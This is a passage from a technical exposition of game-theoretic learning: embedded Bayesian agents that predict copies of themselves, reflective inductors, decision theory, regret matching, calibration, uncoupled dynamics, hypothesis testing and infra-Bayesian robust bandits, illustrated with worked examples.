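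Ann could learn p and q by playing repeatedly, as in this example, which adapts one from Meulemans and colleagues to these payoffs. Ann and Bob run the same program but don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. Ann starts with a probability of 0.25 that Bob's policy is an exact copy of hers and 0.75 that it is an independent draw from the same prior. Under that prior, if a policy has met only defection so far, the probability that it first cooperates in round 1 is 0.4, in round 2 is 0.2, in round 3 is 0.1, and so on, halving each round. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it never cooperates. Bob has the same beliefs about Ann.

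| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | p | q | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.77 | 1.55 |

Both agents defect in the first two rounds. Copies always make the same move, while independent policies do so only some of the time, so each match raises each agent's probability that the other is a copy. In round 3 both cooperate, and that probability rises to 0.77. Cooperation is always better when the probability is above 1/2, so they cooperate forever.

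If they had started with a probability of 1/11 or less, they would have defected forever. If Ann did not treat her own action as evidence, she would predict in round 3 that Bob cooperates with probability 0.25 whatever she does. She would then expect to earn 0.75 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

In this model, no universe contains a causal link between Ann's and Bob's simultaneous moves. Ann's move affects her forecast of Bob's only because she is uncertain which universe she is in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, their agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

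### Why would a prior link two agents?

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect agents to resemble each other. The agents may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built from the same model, or they may have separately reached the same solution to the same problem.

A prior that allows for copies makes forecasts better when agents are alike and only slightly worse when they are not. Suppose Ann's policy has a prior probability of 0.01. If she treats Bob's policy as independent, the prior weight on both using it is 0.0001. If she also gives a probability of 0.25 to Bob being a copy, that weight rises to about 0.0026. In the theory of Solomonoff's forecaster, the logarithm of this weight limits the total forecasting error, so allowing for copies lowers the limit from 13.3 bits to 8.6. If Bob uses a different policy, it raises the limit by only 0.4 bits.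 These are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by less. Averaged over all the universes in the prior, however, forecasts that allow for copies are never worse.

Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program for a world with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior always links an agent to its environment, whichever language the programs are written in. They argue that agents who start from this prior should think it likely that they are facing copies of themselves, and so end up cooperating.

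The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion. A particular pair of copies is much simpler than a particular pair of different agents, but there are many more pairs of different agents. Whether Ann and Bob cooperate depends on the total probability that they are copies, which was 0.25 in the example. That total depends on how briefly the programming language can specify a second copy of the same program, compared with a new program.

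### Two new kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes the other players' policies stay the same. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore never a Nash equilibrium, even between copies of the same agent. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives, which differ in how a player forecasts the consequences of an action it never takes.

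| Equilibrium | What each policy is a best response to | Can copies cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' actual policies, held fixed | No |
| Subjective embedded | The player's own beliefs about its universe, which must give the right probability to everything that happens | Yes |
| Embedded | The actual universe, with a rule shared by all players for forecasting the results of actions they never take | Yes |

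In a subjective embedded equilibrium, much depends on the player's beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob always cooperate. Ann could assign probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and a positive probability δ to mutual defection. However small δ is, she then expects Bob to defect if she does, so she cooperates. She could instead assign δ to the outcome where she defects and Bob cooperates. She would then expect Bob to cooperate even if she defects, so she would defect to get a payoff of 5. As δ approaches 0, both sets of beliefs fit a history of permanent cooperation equally well, but only the first gives Ann a reason to keep cooperating.

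An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by requiring all players to use the same probability distribution over the universes that known relations between them allow. For example, if a designer has announced that both players run the same program, every universe where one cooperates and the other defects is ruled out. If the shared distribution instead holds the others' policies fixed, any Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does.

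This differs from a correlated equilibrium, an older concept in which a common device sends each player a private recommendation. A player deciding whether to disobey assumes that the others will follow their recommendations either way, so the device can't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### When do the players get there?

Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It applies to the same kind of repeated game, if three further conditions hold:

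- Each player's mixture contains a grain of truth about its actual universe, including its own policy.
- The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability.
- Each player plays an exact best response to the mixture's forecasts.

For every ε above 0, there is then a round after which the players are, with probability above 1 − ε, in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Here ε measures the error in each player's forecasts of the rest of the game, not the reward the player gives up. If all the players also use the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. If their priors treat everyone's policies as independent, the result is Kalai and Lehrer's approximate Nash equilibrium.

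The second condition is necessary because an agent can't forecast what follows an action it gives zero probability. Agents that use logical inductors face the same difficulty when they can prove they won't take an action. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies the condition. But then the agent's forecast for an action it would almost never take depends on universes it considers very unlikely, and it will rarely have experience to correct that forecast.

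A grain of truth is also harder to specify here than in ordinary forecasting, where the truth doesn't depend on the forecaster's prior. Lowering the initial probability of a copy from 0.25 to 0.05 makes Ann and Bob defect forever instead of only in rounds 1 and 2, so changing their prior also changes what they have to predict.

If the players don't know the game, the equilibrium they reach may mean very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. A player may avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs, as the mismatcher does when it never plays tails, and this can happen whether or not it predicts itself.

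In an unknown game, an ordinary Bayesian agent can imitate cooperation between copies. It could assign some probability to an environment that copies its move and rewards it accordingly. Ann would then cooperate because she believes her move makes Bob cooperate, which is false if Bob chooses at the same moment. An embedded agent doesn't need this belief, because it can attribute the matching moves to the similarity between the two agents.

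### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorem assumes that each agent's mixture contains the universe that agent is in. Predicting actions and observations together doesn't guarantee this. For example, Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI (2025) predicts them together using Solomonoff's mixture over ordinary programs, but that mixture doesn't include joint AIXI's own behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One adapts Wyeth and colleagues' construction with a reflective oracle. The other is a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, with an oracle designed for it. Each query to this oracle consists of a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, and the oracle returns whether the inductor gives that bit a probability above the threshold. Actions and observations are sequences of bits, and a program can find the probability of each bit by binary search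 on the threshold, as with a reflective oracle.

The definition goes in a circle:

1. The oracle answers questions about the inductor's forecasts.
2. Those forecasts are a weighted average over programs.
3. The programs can query the oracle, so their behaviour depends on its answers.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every prior that a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's, some oracle gives consistent answers. Like a reflective oracle, this oracle may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold. They leave open whether a given prior can have more than one such oracle. If it can, two agents with the same prior might disagree because they use different oracles.

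The inductor's main advantage over a reflective oracle is that it keeps the weight of programs that never produce an output separate from its forecasts of actual outputs. Suppose such programs have 40% of the current weight, and the other 60% is split evenly between programs that output heads and programs that output tails. The inductor gives heads and tails 0.3 each and leaves 0.4 for a universe that produces nothing further, which Meulemans and colleagues interpret as one in which the agent ceases to exist. A reflective oracle would divide the 0.4 arbitrarily between heads and tails, so its forecast of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

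This advantage comes with two restrictions. A single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors, but all agents that use the inductor's oracle must have the same prior, so the players must agree on even more in advance. A program must also set a limit on its queries for each bit it outputs before it makes them. An agent may need infinitely many queries to compare two actions exactly or to plan over an endless future, so it has to look a finite number of rounds ahead and accept a nearly optimal action.

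Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can get stuck, as Self-AIXI can. But if they look further and further ahead and compare actions more and more accurately, they approach the same kind of equilibrium as unlimited planners, except that their responses are only nearly optimal. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future from the start.

### Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

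Philosophers have long disputed whether Ann should treat her own choice as evidence about Bob. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the action doesn't affect. A causal reasoner therefore uses the same value for p and q, and defects.

The strongest case for evidential reasoning is a single game between exact copies. If both run the same deterministic program on the same input, they make the same move, so they get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Two evidential reasoners who know they are copies cooperate, while two causal reasoners defect. Meulemans and colleagues also cite Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who has constructed cases in which causal reasoners make plans and then act against them.

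A causal reasoner can reply that Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, so defecting earns her more whatever he does. A friend who could see Bob's choice would want her to defect whether he cooperated or defected. On this view, two causal reasoners do worse because each faces a defector, and an evidential reasoner who faced the same defector would get 0.

Causal reasoners often make the same point with a medical example. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smokers would get cancer more often than other people, but quitting would not lower their risk, because it would not change whether they had the gene. Someone who quit to avoid evidence of having the gene would only lose the pleasure of smoking.

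Evidential reasoners answer that a person who already knows they like cigarettes has learned whatever that taste reveals about the gene, so the decision to smoke adds no further evidence. This answer doesn't undermine cooperation between copies. Bob's program repeats Ann's whole deliberation, so her choice is still evidence about his until she has finished deliberating.

An experiment would not settle the dispute, because its result depends on how Ann chooses. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate, Bob's action will not follow her coin, and she will find that p equals q. A causal reasoner will say that she has measured the real effect of her action. An evidential reasoner will say that tossing the coin removed the similarity, since Bob copies only her reasoning. An agent that learns about rare actions by exploring at random will therefore collect evidence in favour of defecting.

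Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential reasoning because it allows new forms of cooperation, and because current prediction models estimate what tends to follow an action, not what would follow if something outside the model forced that action. The first reason will persuade only people who already think this cooperation is rational. The second explains why an agent built on such a model might reason evidentially, but doesn't show that it should. Meulemans and colleagues leave aside a third approach, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, partly because it is hard to formalise for a sequence of decisions.

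Even for an evidential reasoner, cooperating can be a mistake if her estimates of p and q are wrong. Suppose Ann believes that p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, but Bob cooperates with probability 0.2 whatever she does. If she cooperates, she will earn 0.6 on average, but she would earn 1.8 by defecting. In a repeated game she would soon notice that Bob rarely cooperates. But if they both always cooperate, she never finds out whether he would have defected if she had.

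### Agents built on the same model

A foundation model, such as a language model, is a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. An agent built on one produces a sequence of actions and observations, and the model can predict both. Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose embedded Bayesian agents as an idealised picture of such systems. Many foundation-model agents are also instances of the same base model, the clearest case of a shared origin.

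Meulemans and colleagues criticise the way developers currently use predictive models. Developers first train a model to predict, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which doesn't account for other agents that are also learning. They propose that the agent use its predictions to anticipate how it and the other agents will change.

These theorems do not establish that agents built on foundation models would cooperate. They require exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and training on finite data guarantees neither. They also concern ideal agents, so they provide no evidence about whether copies of a real model treat their own choices as evidence about each other.

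Randomness is a further obstacle, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability 1/2, draw their random numbers separately, and know this about themselves. Whether one cooperates or defects, the other cooperates half the time, so p = q = 1/2. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. A copy's choice is evidence about the other's only while the copy is uncertain about something they share, such as how the model responds to a new situation. To test the theory on language models, an experiment would have to check whether copies' choices match more often than expected from their known tendencies, and whether the models take this into account when they choose.

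## What can an agent guarantee when its model of the others is wrong?

The convergence theorems for Bayesian agents, including agents that predict themselves, give Ann no guarantee if her prior rules out what Bob does. Other learning methods offer weaker guarantees that hold whatever Bob does.

### Regret

Suppose Ann is the matcher in matching pennies and has won 45 of 100 rounds. Bob played heads 60 times, so she would have won 60 rounds by always playing heads. Her regret is (60 − 45)/100 = 0.15 per round. In general, a player's regret is the average reward that the best single action would have earned against the other players' actual actions, minus the average reward the player got.

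Low regret is a modest aim. If Bob alternates between heads and tails, always choosing the same side wins half the rounds. Ann then has no regret if she also wins half, although a player who noticed the pattern would win them all.

In 1957 James Hannan proved that a player can make its average regret vanish in the long run against any opponent. The player has to randomise. If a matcher is deterministic, a mismatcher can run a copy of it and win every round, even though the matcher would have won at least half the rounds either by always playing heads or by always playing tails.

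A stricter measure, internal regret, compares actions in pairs. Ann's internal regret for heads is what she would have gained by playing tails in every round where she played heads. With two actions, the larger of the two internal regrets equals ordinary regret. With three or more, a player can do as well as any single action would have done, yet still have been able to gain by replacing one action with another every time she used it.

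### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2000, describe a learning method called regret matching. After each round, the player takes three steps:

1. Take the action j just played. For every other action k, calculate how much higher the average reward so far would have been with k in place of j in every round where the player used j. Count a loss as 0.
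2. Switch to k with a probability equal to this regret divided by a fixed number μ.
3. Otherwise, play j again.

The number μ must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating j. The table shows one possible start to a game of matching pennies with μ = 2. The players choose their first coins arbitrarily.

| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher | Matcher's regret | Mismatcher's regret | Chance of switching next |
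|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | 1 | 0 | Matcher 0.50 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 1 | 0 | Matcher 0.50 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0.20 | Mismatcher 0.10 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0.33 | Mismatcher 0.17 |

The mismatcher starts losing in round 3 but has no regret until round 5, because tails won the first two rounds. After five rounds, tails has won two and lost three, so always playing heads would have won one more round.

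Neither player forecasts anything. Each needs to know only its own payoffs and the history of play, and Hart and Mas-Colell describe a variant that uses only the player's own past actions and rewards. The chance of repeating an action is important because, in a game where both players want their coins to match, two players who always switched after a mismatch could both keep switching forever and never match.

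An opponent who knows this method can keep the player's regret above zero. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works against any opponent, in which the player makes a fresh random choice each round. Suppose Ann's regret is 0.3 for having played heads and 0.1 for having played tails. She then plays heads with probability 1/4, so that probability times regret is the same for heads and tails. If Bob plays heads, Ann has a 1/4 chance of winning with heads, which reduces the larger regret, and a 3/4 chance of losing with tails, which increases the smaller one. Weighted by the size of the regrets, these effects cancel on average, and the same is true if Bob plays tails.

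Ann's total regret therefore grows only through chance, like a random walk's distance from its starting point. In matching pennies, each expected regret after t rounds is at most 1/√t, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. This holds even if Bob knows the probabilities of Ann's next move, as long as he doesn't know the result of her random draw. Ann needs no prior, and an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic immediately.

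### What players without regret arrive at

If every player's internal regrets shrink to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a referee draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

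Suppose two drivers, Ann and Bob, meet at a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, each gets 0. The referee chooses with equal probability between "both give way", "only Ann goes" and "only Bob goes".

If the referee tells Ann to go, she knows that Bob will give way, so going earns 7 instead of 6. If the referee tells her to give way, Bob is equally likely to go or give way, so giving way earns her 4 on average and going earns 3.5. She obeys in both cases, and so does Bob. Each gets 5 on average, while no Nash equilibrium of this game gives both drivers more than 4.67.

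In a correlated equilibrium, a player told to play j can't gain on average by playing k instead. Internal regret measures the same gain using the actual frequencies of play. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that these frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's internal regrets vanish. The players need no referee, because the history they have all observed can coordinate their actions.

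In matching pennies, the matcher has no regret for heads only if the pair heads–heads is at least as frequent as heads–tails (with the matcher's coin first). The other three conditions are similar, and together they give

heads–heads ≥ heads–tails ≥ tails–tails ≥ tails–heads ≥ heads–heads.

Each pair of actions must therefore occur a quarter of the time, as it does when both players toss fair coins. In other games the set of correlated equilibria can be large, and play may keep moving near it without settling on one equilibrium. Young (2007) notes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that if the players eliminate only ordinary regret, play approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain by deciding, before hearing the referee's recommendation, to ignore it.

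### Calibrated forecasts

A player's forecasts can also be calibrated without a correct hypothesis. If they are calibrated, heads comes up in about 70% of the rounds for which the player forecast a 70% chance of heads. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proves that players reach the set of correlated equilibria if their forecasts of each other are calibrated and they play a best response to the current forecast.

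The proof starts from the fact that heads was the best response to Ann's forecast in every round in which she played it. Calibration means that Bob's actual frequencies over those rounds are close to the average of her forecasts. Heads must then be a best response to those frequencies too, so she can't regret playing it.

This argument requires a fixed rule for ties. Suppose each player always forecasts that the other will play heads with probability 1/2, and both break the tie by playing tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Every forecast is calibrated, but the matcher wins every round. With a fixed rule, such as always playing heads in a tie, these forecasts would no longer be calibrated and the players would have to change them.

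David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated for every sequence. A mismatcher defeats any such forecaster by choosing heads whenever the forecast probability of heads is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, so the observed frequencies never match the forecasts.

Randomising solves the problem. Suppose heads has come up too often after forecasts of 0.45 and too rarely after forecasts of 0.55, and the two total errors are equal. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.45 and 0.55. If Bob plays heads, the first error grows by 0.55 or the second shrinks by 0.45, with equal probability, so the combined error grows by 0.05 on average. The result is the same if he plays tails. With forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the combined error would grow by only 0.01 on average. Foster and Vohra's randomised method achieves calibration against any opponent, so a player who uses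 it doesn't have to assume that the others are rational.

Calibration doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach. Foster and Vohra show that, for almost every game, each correlated equilibrium results from some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, get closer to Nash equilibrium with a deterministic forecaster that meets a weaker standard of calibration. The frequencies of play approach averages of Nash equilibria, and the forecasts are often close to a single one. But all the players must use the same public forecast, so the method needs something like a shared oracle.

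### Why learners can miss Nash equilibrium

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. Regret matching is uncoupled, and so is any rule that players can follow without knowing each other's payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study deterministic uncoupled rules under which the players' probabilities change smoothly over time. They prove that no such rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one equilibrium.

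One of their proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wins by showing a different side from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three play heads with probability 1/2. Suppose an uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium.

1. Raise player 3's reward for one of its two ways of winning from 1 to 1.04. Player 1 now has to play heads with probability 0.51 to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two probabilities stay at 0.5.
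2. The players must stay at this new equilibrium once they reach it, so player 1 makes no adjustment at 0.51, 0.5 and 0.5.
3. Player 1's adjustments can't depend on player 3's payoffs. Player 1 therefore makes no adjustment at these probabilities in the original game either, although 0.51 is wrong there.
4. The same argument applies to each player and every small error, so no player corrects an error of their own.

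If the equilibrium were stable, the volume of a small region of starting points around it would shrink. The rate of shrinkage is the sum of the rates at which the players correct their own errors, and that sum is zero. So some small errors must grow.

The proof doesn't assume that the players are rational. A rule that moved everyone straight towards the equilibrium would work, but each player would need to know the others' payoffs to locate it. Uncoupled rules can succeed in special classes of games. In a two-player game of pure conflict, for example, each player can work out the other's payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, that coordination obeys a conservation law, so that if the definition of the equilibrium doesn't include coordination, the learning process has to supply it.

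### Testing hypotheses

Players can get closer to Nash equilibrium by searching at random. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who start with no knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs, not even probabilities. Young describes a simple version:

1. Choose a hypothesis about the opponent at random, such as "Bob plays heads with probability 0.62 in every round".
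2. Play a smoothed best response to it, which favours the better actions without making any of them certain.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s. A test compares the hypothesis with the opponent's actions over the next s rounds.
4. If the difference exceeds a tolerance τ, choose a new hypothesis at random. Otherwise, keep the old one.

When both players happen to hold hypotheses that fit each other's behaviour, the hypotheses usually pass their tests and the players keep them. For any ε above 0, if s is large enough and τ is small enough, the players are in an ε-equilibrium in at least a share 1 − ε of all rounds. With ε = 0.05, in at least 95% of rounds neither player could gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy. The theorem doesn't limit how badly they play in the remaining rounds.

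Those bad rounds keep recurring, because a correct hypothesis can fail a test by chance. If Bob tosses a fair coin, the frequency of heads in 100 rounds will differ from 1/2 by more than 0.1 about once in 28 tests. Each time, Ann discards a correct hypothesis and starts searching again. With 1,000 rounds per test, this happens less than once in a billion tests. If the players lengthen their tests and tighten their tolerance slowly enough, the probability that they are far from equilibrium in a given round approaches zero.

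Random search can also be very slow. If a game has ten probabilities that the players must all guess to within 0.05, a random draw succeeds about once in ten billion attempts.

The theorem about uncoupled rules does not apply to this method, because the method is random and the players remember their current hypotheses. Young reports a related theorem about uncoupled players whose choices depend only on the last s rounds. However large s is, no rule makes their behaviour almost surely converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. But Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that experimenting at random and remembering two rounds is enough in games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

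In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) also let players sometimes replace a hypothesis that has passed its test. Players do this less often when their rewards are high. Play converges to a subset of the approximate Nash equilibria.

Statistical tests can also support cooperation between players who have agreed to randomise. If Ann and Bob agree to cooperate 90% of the time, a single defection doesn't show that either has broken the agreement, but grim trigger would still end their cooperation. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies how players can use tests to detect violations instead.

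### Opponents who react

Regret can be misleading when opponents respond to what a player does. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperate for 100 rounds. Ann earns 300. Regret is usually calculated with Bob's 100 moves held fixed, in which case Ann could have earned 500 by defecting every time. But Bob would have responded by defecting from round 2 onwards, so she would have earned 5 + 99 × 1 = 104.

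By this measure, Ann's regret for cooperating is 2 per round. If she defects throughout, she has no regret, because cooperating against the same defections by Bob would have earned her even less. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) points out that two players who eliminate ordinary regret end up defecting, although tit-for-tat would earn them three times as much.

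Policy regret instead compares Ann's reward with what another policy would have earned, given how Bob would have reacted to it. This is the right comparison, but Ann can't always make policy regret small. Suppose one possible Bob cooperates forever only if Ann cooperates in round 1, and another cooperates forever only if she defects in round 1. Whatever she does first, one of them would punish her permanently, and she can't undo her choice after learning which one she faces.

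The guarantees therefore need limits on how long opponents remember. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's policy depends only on the learner's last m policies. A learner that repeats one policy m times sees the opponent's long-run response to it and can compare that policy with others.

Liu and colleagues measure an agent's regret against alternative strategies, and allow both these alternatives and the opponents' strategies to react to the history and change over time. They prove that regret can vanish only if the alternatives don't change too much and the strategies have limited memory. One of their algorithms assumes it can call a solver for a difficult optimisation problem, and another requires opponents to change slowly. If all players can run such algorithms, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments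 with games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating, the algorithms sometimes led to more cooperation and higher rewards.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the opponent

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed keeping hypotheses but letting them be incomplete. Suppose Bob's program is far too complex for Ann to run, but in every even-numbered round he repeats his previous coin. Ann can adopt this pattern as her hypothesis without assigning any probability to his coins in odd rounds. If she copies his previous coin in even rounds and tosses a fair coin in odd ones, she will win at least 3/4 of the rounds on average. Her hypothesis can be simpler than Bob's program, as long as it is correct about the even rounds.

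Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with an urn containing an unknown mixture of balls. A Bayesian assigns a single probability to drawing red, while someone less certain might say only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A credal set is a closed convex set of distributions, where convex means that the set includes every weighted average of its members.

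Kosoy has used two rules for choosing with such sets. Suppose option A pays 0.5 and option B pays an unknown amount between 0.4 and 1. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, chooses the option with the best worst case, which is A because B may pay only 0.4. Her earlier Bayes-Savage agents minimise the largest possible regret, so they choose B. It can pay at most 0.1 less than A, while A can pay up to 0.5 less than B.

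An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also contain more than a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that each element of such a hypothesis combines a probabilistic part with an offset. The offset accounts for reward in histories that did not occur, which helps the agent keep to its original plan as it learns.

The agent still has to learn which incomplete hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary, who secretly chooses the true hypothesis at the start. In each round:

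1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward that depends on the action and the outcome.

Let V be the highest average reward that a player who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee with a single action. The learner's regret over T rounds is TV minus its expected total reward. This regret is easier to keep low than ordinary regret, because the benchmark is a player who knows the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

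For a class of problems in which hypotheses are systems of linear equations, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner whose regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Its average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, which is close to the best possible rate. Its computing time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have fast algorithms.

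A simpler learner in the same paper shows how this works. For each action, it keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible, and it chooses the action with the best worst case. It plays that action for a block of rounds and compares the average outcome with the set. If the average falls outside the set, the learner enlarges it. Otherwise the reward was about as good as expected, apart from chance. The learner never has to learn about things the adversary could do but doesn't.

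These results do not show that two such learners will play well against each other. Kosoy and Pathak describe the grain of truth problem as open despite the progress with reflective oracles, because they want a general and natural class of strategies that includes the learner for that class. Their theorem also requires the outcomes allowed for an action to stay the same from round to round. Ann's hypothesis can meet this requirement and include tit-for-tat only if it allows Bob to do anything after either move. Cooperating then guarantees Ann a payoff of 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so she defects. To represent Bob's reaction, Ann would have to treat a policy played for many rounds as a single action.

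Choosing for the worst case can also forgo gains that would be possible with a better model. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that chess programs traditionally assumed a perfect opponent, but researchers found they could do better by exploiting real players' limitations. In games where players could cooperate, both may end up worse off. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting a hare always yields 1. If Ann knows nothing about Bob's choice, she can guarantee 1 only by hunting a hare. Bob reasons the same way, so both get 1 instead of 4.

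Ann would choose differently if she had a more specific hypothesis about Bob. If she knows that he hunts the stag with probability at least 0.8, she can expect at least 3.2 from joining him. But Bob will behave that way only if he has a similar hypothesis about her, and worst-case reasoning gives neither of them a reason to start hunting the stag.
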